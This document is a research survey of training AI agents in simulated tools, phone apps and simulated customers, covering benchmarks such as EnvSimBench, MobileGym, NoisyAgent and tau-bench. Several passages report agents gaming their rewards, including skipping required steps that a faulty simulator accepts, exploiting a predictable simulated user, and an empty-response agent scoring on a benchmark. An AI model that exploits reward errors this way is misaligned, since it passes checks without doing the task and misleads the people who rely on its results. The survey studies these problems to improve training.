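| τ²-bench, airline and retail | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| AgentBench, three parts | 31.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 | – |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Stronger models wrote both the agent's side of these trajectories and the tools' replies, so the results don't show how much the simulated environment contributed.

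The reinforcement learning results on OfficeBench are more direct evidence. After practice with simulated replies, the agent solved 64.7% of tasks involving two office applications and 34.5% of those involving three. After practice in OfficeBench itself, it solved 60.8% and 28.6%. Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the difference to better feedback. OfficeBench returns a fixed error message, while a reply from o4-mini might include the reason for the error, such as a meeting that overlaps with the lunch break. Such explanations can speed up learning, but an agent that relies on them may struggle with software that doesn't provide them.

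The paper makes no such comparison on τ²-bench, where a wrong database entry can fail the whole task. Code worked better than a language model as the environment in at least one direct test, where Agent World Model's programs beat a GPT-5 simulator on all three benchmarks.

### The right reply and the wrong record

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models can simulate software. They ran 400 single tool calls in 167 of EnvScaler's generated environments and recorded the results. Seven models then predicted the tool's reply and every change to the stored data for each call. The models received the tool's source code and the complete stored data as it was before the call, which is more information than Simia's or DreamGym's simulators get.

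The models were almost perfect when a call changed nothing. When it changed something, their accuracy fell sharply.

| Changes to stored data | Data correct, range across seven models | Data correct, GPT-5.4 | Reply correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 100% | 71% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 36% | 82% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 24% | 70% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 2% | 74% |
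| 6 | 0–8% | 8% | 74% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 26% | 74% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes. Blocking ten consecutive days in a rental calendar, for instance, requires ten nearly identical entries, which are easy to predict. Changes to several different kinds of record are harder to predict.

One call checks a one-time password and changes five fields. Six of the seven models returned the correct confirmation, but none got all five fields right, partly because one field records the exact time of the check. A model can't determine that time from source code, and an agent may never need it to the second, so the test is stricter than some training requires. Still, times and automatically generated IDs appeared in only about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes.

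Models often missed side effects. For example, when someone returns equipment, the software updates its status and also creates a log entry. Among failures on calls with three or more changes, models left out new records in 68% to 79% of the cases that required one. They also rejected valid requests for false reasons. Four models refused to add three wildlife sightings. One treated the sightings as duplicates within a minute of each other, though they were more than eleven days apart. The other three treated valid latitudes as invalid.

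A wrong record is hardest to notice when the reply is right. On calls with five changes, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right reply in 73% of the cases where it got the data wrong, and GLM-5 did so in 90%. A simulated airline might, for example, confirm Mia Li's booking without deducting her travel certificate. The agent would see no error, and a later step might let it spend the same certificate again.

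Reasoning before answering helped only some models. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on calls that changed data rose from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 23%. Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model for simulation. Overall, it got 45.3% of the final data correct, compared with 42.3% for the best of seven larger models, but it managed only 2% on calls with five changes. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. For now, the results favor using language-model simulators for browsing and searching rather than for bookings and payments.

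### How an agent learns to exploit the errors

An agent can come to depend on such errors without planning to cheat. Suppose it tries eight times to buy the black trousers and fails each time, once because it never selected a size. The simulator overlooks the missing size and marks that attempt as a success. As the only success in its group, the attempt gets a large positive advantage. The agent then becomes more likely to skip the size, and the training reward rises as the simulator accepts more of these purchases, all of which would fail in a shop that runs code.

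*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in WebShop by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, either in a publicly available language-model simulator or in the original shop. After 120 updates, the simulator-trained agent bought a fully correct item in 51.5% of test tasks, compared with 65.0% for the agent trained in the original shop.

They also replayed the simulator-trained agents' actions in the original shop. False successes, which the simulator had accepted but the shop rejected, rose from 37 of every 1,024 attempts after 30 updates to 131 after 75. Some increase is natural as an agent completes more purchases, but false failures, which the simulator had rejected but the shop accepted, stayed between 8 and 12, so the errors increasingly favoured the agent.

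An error that affects every attempt in a group does no harm in GRPO, because the agent learns nothing from equal rewards. But such errors were rare. Across nine trained agents, 422 of the 434 groups with a wrong reward also had wrong advantages.

DreamGym's results look better than this. With the same base model and algorithm, an agent trained in DreamGym scored 68.3% on WebShop, slightly above its baseline. DreamGym's simulator is different, and its retrieved examples or written reasoning may prevent some false successes. Chen and colleagues don't report how many false successes occurred, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

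Correcting rewards can recover some of the loss. When Mao and colleagues corrected the false successes in half of the groups and left the simulated pages unchanged, the final score was 60.5%, compared with 45.0% without corrections. In another experiment, they replayed only the quarter of the groups where a correction was likely to change the advantages most, and the score was 61.0%. Replaying a random quarter gave 53.5%.

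The best result came from mixing the two environments. An agent that trained in the original shop for 30 updates, then did a random half of its practice there and the rest in the simulator, reached 68.5% after 150 updates. Training only in the original shop reached 63.5% and used the shop more. The advantage is uncertain because the mixed run had scored 52.5% 30 updates earlier. Still, even a modest number of checks against working software seems worthwhile if the simulator assigns the rewards.

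An agent can exploit a simulated user in a similar way. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards in training while its competence declined.

### SIMA 2 in generated three-dimensional worlds

Google DeepMind has tried this kind of training in 3D worlds with SIMA 2, an agent that sees a game's screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse. In a preliminary experiment reported in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the agent practised in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates explorable scenes from text or images. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, rated a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the rated attempts. After practice in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural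 scenes. Some of this gain could reflect behaviour that Gemini rates too generously. That is less of a concern in a test in ASKA, a Viking survival game that runs ordinary code. Gemini set the practice tasks and rated the attempts, but a person gave the instructions when the improved agent was tested. The agent built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 had not managed.

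## MobileGym: trained on a simulated phone, tested on a real one

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulators. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on simulated phone apps and then tested it on a physical phone. This directly measures how much of an improvement in simulation carries over to the real phone.

### Phone apps rebuilt in a browser

Real phone apps make poor training environments. WeChat and Alipay keep messages and balances on their own servers, so a training program can't read them to check a result or restore them for the next attempt, and it can't undo a real payment.

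MobileGym replaces real phone apps with imitations that run in a web browser. Twelve resemble everyday apps such as WeChat, Reddit and Spotify, and 16 provide system functions such as settings and contacts. Developers explored each real app and wrote down how it behaved, and coding agents then programmed the imitation. Building all 28 took about 60 person-days. The agent sees only screenshots and acts by tapping, swiping and typing, so the imitations have to reproduce what happens on the screen but not the companies' servers.

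The training program can save everything the agent can change as JSON, a structured text format. It can edit this record to set up a task, copy it to start eight identical attempts, and compare the versions from before and after each attempt. In one task, the agent must search for "camping" in the social app RedNote and send the title of the first note to a WeChat contact named Xiaohong. The checking program can confirm that Xiaohong received the message and detect whether the agent messaged anyone else. When a task requires an answer, the agent enters it in a form with separate fields for numbers, dates and text, so the checking program doesn't have to interpret a free-form reply.

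Each copy of the simulated phone uses about 400 MB of memory and starts in three seconds. In the team's measurements, AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs a full Android emulator, used 4.5 GB and took 78 seconds to start. One server ran 256 copies of MobileGym at once and finished the whole test set in about six minutes.

### Ten training steps

MobileGym has 160 task templates for training and another 256 for testing. Each template can vary the wording, names, amounts and starting data. The test set is harder than the training set, since 36% of its tasks involve more than one app, compared with 12% in training.

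Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can read images. Each training step used 12 tasks with eight attempts at each, run in parallel on 96 simulated phones. The run lasted only ten steps, or 960 attempts at no more than 120 different tasks, so the agent can't have practised all 160 templates.

The reward starts from p, the fraction of the task's checks that the agent passed, and shrinks for certain mistakes:

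r = p × 0.8 (if it reached the goal but changed something unrelated) × 0.8 (if it wrongly declared the task complete) × 0.5 (if it reached the goal and then gave up, or carried on until its steps ran out)

An agent that passes three of four checks and wrongly declares success gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. One that completes the whole task but never stops gets 0.5, so the formula puts a lot of weight on stopping at the right time.

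The table shows success rates in simulation, in percent. The difficulty levels come from the scores of eight other models.

| Difficulty | Test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 71.2 | 92.5 |
| Moderate | 73 | 12.3 | 37.7 |
| Hard | 83 | 0.6 | 11.7 |
| Very hard | 80 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| All | 256 | 9.4 | 22.2 |

### Fifty-nine tasks on a real phone

Running every test task on one phone would have taken too long, so Wu and colleagues used the simulated results to choose which tasks to run on it. They ran both models four times on each task in simulation and sorted the tasks by the number of passes.

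| Group | Untrained model | Trained model | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear improvement | 0 or 1 passes | 3 or 4 passes | 26 |
| Already able | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 21 |
| Clear decline | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Both fail | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 189 |
| Everything else | – | – | 20 |

After the team excluded the tasks that both models failed, 67 remained. The team dropped eight of these because it couldn't reproduce the starting conditions or undo the result on the real phone. Each model then attempted the other 59 tasks once on a Redmi Note 12 Turbo. A vision model judged success from screenshots, and people reviewed all 118 attempts and corrected its mistakes.

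| Setting | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |
| Sim-to-real gap | 1.7 points | 3.8 points | – |

On the real phone, training raised the success rate by 40.7 percentage points, which is 95.1% of the 42.8-point gain in simulation. The untrained model solved 19 of the 59 tasks on the phone, and the trained model solved 43. One more failure by the trained model would have lowered the share to 91%, so the 95.1% figure is less precise than it looks.

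The trained model also got past an obstacle it had not met in training. One task was to publish a Reddit post, and the real community required a topic label first. The untrained model tapped the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model tapped it twice, detected an asterisk beside the label field, chose "Tech" and published the post.

The average gap is small because two larger gaps in opposite directions offset each other. On the phone, the agents answered questions in free text instead of filling in MobileGym's form. On 12 question tasks where training had clearly helped, the untrained model scored 2% in simulation and 25% on the phone. Part of the simulated gain therefore came from learning to use a form that real users would never see. On the other 47 tasks, the untrained model scored 42% in simulation and 34% on the phone, a gap of 8 points. The trained model's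 gap on those tasks was 6 points.

Wu and colleagues call the experiment an existence proof, and the main reason for caution is how they selected the tasks. They chose tasks that at least one model could sometimes do in simulation, many of them because training had helped with them in simulation. The 40-point gain on the phone therefore doesn't show how much training helps on phone tasks in general, since the simulated gain over the whole test set was 12.8 points. They also tested both models on the phone with 15 of the 189 tasks that both had failed in simulation, and both failed all 15. But an agent that could do 18% of such tasks would fail all 15 about one time in twenty.

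Layouts, app data, contacts and places also differed between the simulator and the real phone. This makes the comparison less controlled, but it also makes it less likely that the agent had just memorised the simulator. The eight excluded tasks were among those where a simulator is most useful, such as permanent changes to an account, so the phone test can't show whether training for them transfers. MobileGym also leaves out fraud checks, sudden delays and live recommendations.

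### A hundred tasks chosen in advance

*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a stricter test. It fixed 100 tasks in 20 apps before seeing any results and trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds. The model's average success rate rose from 46.3% to 65.0% in simulation and from 42.3% to 58.7% on real devices, so 87.5% of the simulated gain carried over. This is a better estimate than MobileGym's 95%, though the agent had trained on simulated versions of all 20 apps, and the tasks again excluded irreversible actions.

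Trace2World builds its apps from recordings of people using the real ones. Language models combine the recordings into a description of each app's pages, data and rules, then turn it into code. A checker replays every recorded task in the new app and compares the result with the recording.

To find out whether this check matters, Wang and colleagues also built versions that they tested without the recordings. Training in these versions raised the simulated score by 17.7 points but the real score by only 9.7, so 54.7% of the gain carried over. With the recordings, the simulated gain was 16.7 points and the real gain 15.7, so 94.0% carried over. The simulated scores alone would not have revealed this difference. These figures come from an earlier stage of training than the 87.5%.

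In the real Meituan delivery app, for example, the first tap on "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation without changing the setting. A copy made with another reconstruction method switched the setting off immediately. An agent trained in that copy could learn to stop after one tap, and the simulator would reward it every time.

### When only screenshots show the result

MobileGym's checking program can read the simulated apps' data, but on the real phone the team had only screenshots to judge from. Qwen3.6-Plus, the model they used as judge, got 12 of the 118 attempts wrong, or about 10%. It marked eight failed attempts as successes and four successful ones as failures. GPT-5.4 also got 12 wrong, but not all the same ones.

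The errors would have changed the overall result only a little, because some cancel out. Without the human corrections, the gain on the phone would have been 37.3 points. In training, however, every attempt gets its own reward. If errors occurred independently at this rate, 58% of GRPO's groups of eight would contain at least one wrong reward. Filtered self-training would also train on some failed attempts, since four of the 22 that the judge passed for the untrained model had failed. The judge misjudged some tasks for both models, and an agent can learn to exploit repeated errors like these.

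Training with an imperfect judge can still help. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained the same agent in three ways and tested each version on 149 new tasks in live WeChat mini-apps, which are small programs that run inside WeChat. People graded the results.

| Training | Real tasks solved | Cost per training step |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 55 | – |
| Live mini-apps, vision-model judge | 61 | $240 |
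| Simulated copies, vision-model judge | 62 | $0.50 |
| Simulated copies, checking program | 63 | $0 |

The paper reports that simulated training beat live training, but the difference was only one or two tasks, which is too small to show this. The difference in cost is much clearer, and most of the cost of live training was phone rental.

The judge was also more lenient than the checking program. In the simulated copies, it passed 72% of the best agent's attempts, while the program gave full marks to 49%. In one case, the judge missed that the agent had booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops. A team that trains on apps whose data it can't read should have people check a sample of the attempts, because the reward may rise even if the agent keeps making such mistakes.

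### Training with deliberate faults

An agent trained in a simulator where every tool works gets no practice with broken ones. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately add faults in *Learning to Act under Noise*. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains agents in simulated service conversations where a language model supplies the disturbances.

Some of the disturbances affect the simulated customer, who may be vague, contradict earlier requests or add irrelevant details. The underlying task stays the same, so the agent can still solve it and the reward remains valid. Other disturbances affect the tools, which may return an error, cut an answer short, give false information or surround the answer with unnecessary detail.

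NoisyAgent disturbs some of the attempts at each task and calculates advantages separately for clean and disturbed attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four disturbed attempts does. In a single group of eight, every success would get an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, the disturbed success gets +1.73 and each clean success +0.58, while the clean failure gets −1.73. Training therefore most strongly reinforces success despite the faults and discourages failure without them.

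Training starts with no disturbances. The program then tracks the difference in success rate between attempts with and without disturbances. When this difference falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes the disturbances harder and applies them to more attempts, up to half of the total.

The table shows average success rates for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The "ordinary RL" columns use GSPO, the algorithm NoisyAgent builds on, which is related to GRPO.

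| Test | With faults: ordinary RL | With faults: NoisyAgent | Without faults: ordinary RL | Without faults: NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8 | 36.4 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
| Airline | 32.5 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Telecom | 34.4 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Food delivery | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| In-store services | 15.0 | 16.3 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Travel | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

On average, NoisyAgent scored 3.8 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with faults and 1.3 points higher on tasks without them. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points. Training with faults therefore helped slightly even on tasks without them.

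Mixing clean and disturbed attempts mattered much more than the schedule. In food delivery, training with a fixed level of disturbance scored 20.0% with faults, only 1.5 points below the full method. When Chen and colleagues disturbed every attempt, the score fell to 13.3%, lower than the 16.0% from training with no faults at all. In AgentRobustBench, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues replaced all of their model's clean training examples with disturbed ones, and its accuracy on clean tasks hardly changed (64.3%, compared with 63.8%). Their tasks needed only one turn, whereas in a long conversation several faults can add up until the agent almost never succeeds, which leaves little signal for GRPO-style training.

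One customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the shop's tools kept producing errors. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then began recommending desk lamps and never processed either return. The NoisyAgent model processed both.

These results probably overstate how well the training prepares an agent for unfamiliar faults. The disturbed tests come from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which bases its disturbances on logs of users' interactions with agents. Its categories include failed tools, misleading results and vague or contradictory customers, and NoisyAgent's training includes all of these. An appendix to *Learning to Act under Noise* also lists the test benchmarks' service areas as training data. The ordinary RL agents were trained on the same areas, so the comparison remains fair, but all the scores may be higher than they would be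 in a new area.

Training an agent to persist can also be a mistake, because repeating a payment after a timeout may charge the customer twice. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains a single agent on episodes that call for different responses to a failed tool, including stopping.

Chen and colleagues tested only in simulated environments, but another experiment tested domain randomisation on the live web. In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by finding and watching online videos. Live video search is slow, so the agent practised on a local collection of 43,751 videos, where searches ran at least 34 times faster. In such a collection, an agent can learn to accept the top result without watching it. The simulator therefore varied every search by reordering the results, adding irrelevant videos, changing descriptions or leaving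 out the right video. On live searches, the model's accuracy rose from 30.0% before training to 36.7% after imitating a stronger model and 40.5% after reinforcement learning in the randomised simulator. Zhou, Li and colleagues report a smaller improvement from the same training without randomisation.

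## τ-bench with real people: what simulated users get wrong

A simulated phone can be realistic enough for training on it to carry over to a real one. A customer-service agent also needs a customer to talk to, and developers usually have a language model play the customer. τ-bench, the source of Mia Li's flight booking, did this in 2024, and AutoForge, EnvScaler and NoisyAgent later used language-model customers to train agents. In 2026, a team at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and compared them with 31 language models.

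### One script and one correct database

τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 tasks in an online shop, where the agent cancels, changes, returns and exchanges orders. In one script, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The script also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

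As in Mia's booking, the reward depends on the final database and on what the agent told the customer:

r = r_action × r_output

In Mei's task, the first factor is 1 if the agent returned the water bottle and changed nothing else, and the second is 1 if its messages contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues noticed that the simulated customer also has weaknesses. In one conversation, it accepted the agent's lamp recommendation without checking whether the lamp met its requirements.

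### The User-Sim Index

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept all 165 tasks and used the same agent, GPT-5.2, throughout. Three people attempted each task, and each of the 31 models then played the same customers. To measure the resemblance, the team created the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- **Communication style** covers the length of the customer's messages, their politeness and how much they vary.
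- **Information pattern** covers how much the customer reveals and how early, including order numbers and other identifiers.
- **Clarification** covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- **Reaction to errors** covers emotion, accusations and changes of plan.
- **Outcome** compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
- **Evaluation** compares the ratings that the model and the people gave the agent in a survey.

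The first four scores come from counts. If simulated customers show a behaviour at rate M and people show it at rate H, then

score = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore scores 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7, on that measure. The last two scores are 100 minus the average difference in percentage points, after the ratings are rescaled to 0–100.

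| Part of the index | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 44.1 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 67.1 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 48.9 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 45.3 |
| Outcome | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
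| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, but it scored nearly 17 points below the agreement between different groups of people. The index is a rough measure because it compares averages, so a simulator whose customers all behave alike can still score well if they match the average person. Rare behaviour also has a large effect on the index, since a simulator that never makes an accusation scores 0 for accusations even if people make one in only one message out of 200.

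### Short answers and wrong reservations

In one shop task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing him typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". He gave his user ID after a login error and wasn't sure which order it was. The return took him eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said without being asked that it had forgotten the order number. It finished in three turns, confirming the order, the item and the refund method in one message and thanking the agent.

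GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifiers per message, while people gave 2.6.

People were also less forgiving when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened a reservation for the wrong trip. The person said so, gave another number, refused to confirm the change and twice repeated that the reservation was wrong. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. GPT-4o changed its plan or proposed an alternative in 19% of its messages, more than twice as often as people did.

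Among the simulators, GPT-4o expressed doubt too often (in 15% of its messages) and UserLM-8B too rarely (3%), compared with 7% for people. Playing a customer who wanted to exchange a luggage set, GPT-4o wondered whether it was "cursed with bad luck today". The person with the same script just asked whether the exchange was possible.

A simulator that supplies every identifier can remove much of the difficulty from a task. In one test in Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service from the AI company Turing, the agent had to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. It succeeded 89% of the time when the request included the calendar's identifier and 41% of the time when the request only described the calendar in ordinary words, according to Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026). Agents that failed often took the first match without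 checking it, or invented an identifier. Turing doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so the size of the drop may not apply to other agents.

### Higher success rates and kinder ratings

The agent earned the database reward in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Its success rate was below 63.6% with the four models trained specifically to imitate users, but probably because those models had trouble following their scripts rather than because they behaved more like people. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

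A second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found errors in both directions. It had people attempt 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always solved. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed, and 39% of the time on those it had solved in three runs out of five. Some of these differences are due to chance, because an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The errors largely cancelled out on average, with a success rate of 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation.

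The result also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% for the same agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the American participants, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tests with one simulated customer would not see this difference.

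Simulated customers also rate agents more generously than people do. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had held with the agent, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than those people did, on a scale that spans only two points. Its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

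### When the database and the customer disagree

People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned it. The association between reward and people's judgments of success was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. People also gave conversations with and without reward almost identical ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities.

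In these cases the customer is sometimes wrong, since someone who can't see the database may be pleased with a refund that went to the wrong card. In other cases the reward is correct but incomplete, because an agent that properly refuses a forbidden change can earn the full database reward and leave the customer without what they wanted. A company that cares about both correct records and satisfied customers would have to measure both. Training on the database reward alone doesn't reward an agent for being quick or pleasant.

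Some of the disagreement may come from faults in the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o's 35%, because some requests are impossible under the policy and doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state. Such faults distort the success rates more than they distort the comparison between people and simulators, because both faced the same tasks.

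The people in the Carnegie Mellon study were also role-playing. They were paid, lived in the United States and mostly spoke English as their first language. A participant who wants to finish quickly may type less than a real customer would, and one who isn't losing money has less reason to get angry. GPT-5 screened the conversations for quality before the analysis. When tested on 51 conversations labelled by a researcher, it rejected 6 of the 40 good ones, so the screening may have removed some unusual but genuine behaviour. The measures of behaviour rely largely on word lists, which don't show whether a customer's annoyance followed a mistake by the agent.

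### Stronger models were not reliably better customers

OpenAI's newer models tended to make better simulators, with scores on the index rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's scores fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the previous generation. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but its results give little reason to expect that a more capable model will simulate customers more realistically by default.

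Instructions didn't help much either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its rate of expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### What an agent would learn from such customers

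These studies tested finished agents, but the GRPO formula suggests what could go wrong in training. Suppose a customer asks to change a reservation and gives its number. The agent checks that the number belongs to the right trip in half of its attempts and skips the check in the other half. If the simulated customer always gives the right number, both kinds of attempt succeed. All the advantages are then zero, so the agent learns nothing about the value of checking. If checking occasionally leads to a mistake, training will favour the attempts that skip it. The agent can then get an excellent training score, but it will change the wrong reservation when a real customer mixes up two numbers.

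An agent can learn worse habits if its reward is the simulated customer's ratings. It would learn to write replies that the simulator rates as natural, even if people find them robotic.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how the choice of simulated user affects training. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter general chat assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a general model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the final test, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

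| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | Preferred by people over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, yet people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. The two trained assistants were indistinguishable when tested with the role-playing user, so a developer who tested only with that user would have missed the problem. The better simulator brought only a modest improvement, as the last column shows.

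A larger role-playing model didn't produce a better assistant on a separate benchmark of real requests, but a larger model trained on real messages did. Giving the role-playing user varied personalities helped but didn't close the gap.

It is unclear how far this applies to agents that book flights, because the assistants held ordinary conversations without tools and people judged them only on writing tasks. On the separate benchmark, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trained assistants in mathematics and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. A booking also has a right answer, but the agent has to get part of it from the customer. Training a model on real chat messages isn't enough to make it a good simulated customer for τ-bench. UserLM-8B, which was trained this way, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index.

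### Training with customers who leave things out

The obvious remedy is to make the simulated customer less helpful. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use tools by replacing some sentences in the customer's replies with the word "inaudible", without telling the simulated customer. The table gives success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter model on the shop tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

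| Customer in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

The agent trained on full replies lost 11 to 13 points when sentences were missing from the replies, and training on replies with missing sentences didn't help. When told that replies might be incomplete, the agent asked questions about five times as often after an incomplete reply, but its success rate hardly changed.

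Part of the problem may be that GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage. A conversation's success depends partly on which sentences happened to be missing, so training can penalize a sensible question when the conversation fails for that reason. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down, before each action, what the task required and what was still missing. Training then compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. With this method and a short imitation stage, a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 76.8% of ToolWOZ tasks with masked replies, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO. It also did better with full replies. On τ²-bench, the gain for the 4-billion-parameter model was small.

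Real customers are harder in at least one way, because nothing marks where they left something out. The customers in this experiment were all simulated. The two training experiments show that practice with an unrealistic user can fail to help real people, and that just removing information from the user's replies doesn't solve the problem. Neither experiment trained a booking agent in simulation and then tested it with real customers.

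Customers also may not know everything they want when the conversation starts. τ-bench's scripts fix what the customer wants, and the people in the Carnegie Mellon study followed the same scripts. *ACCORD* (2026) adds simulated shoppers and travellers who will compromise on some points, ask for things that don't exist, or discover a preference only when the agent mentions an option. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models tested, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Cursor, which trains its coding model partly on live use, considers the user the hardest part of its environment to simulate.

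## Cursor: a coding model trained on simulated tasks and on live use

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor trains two models on its users' reactions. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX, Cursor's owner, renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept the software that runs its agent. Cursor published the results described here under the old name.

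### When Tab should show a suggestion

Tab predicts the next change to the code whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. For example, if the programmer renames a variable in one line, Tab might suggest the same change three lines down. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing.

Tab is about the simplest case of learning from deployment, because it takes one action at a time and usually gets a reaction at once, and a bad suggestion only distracts the user for a moment. But too many bad suggestions make the editor annoying to use, and sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter to hold back suggestions. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had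 accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

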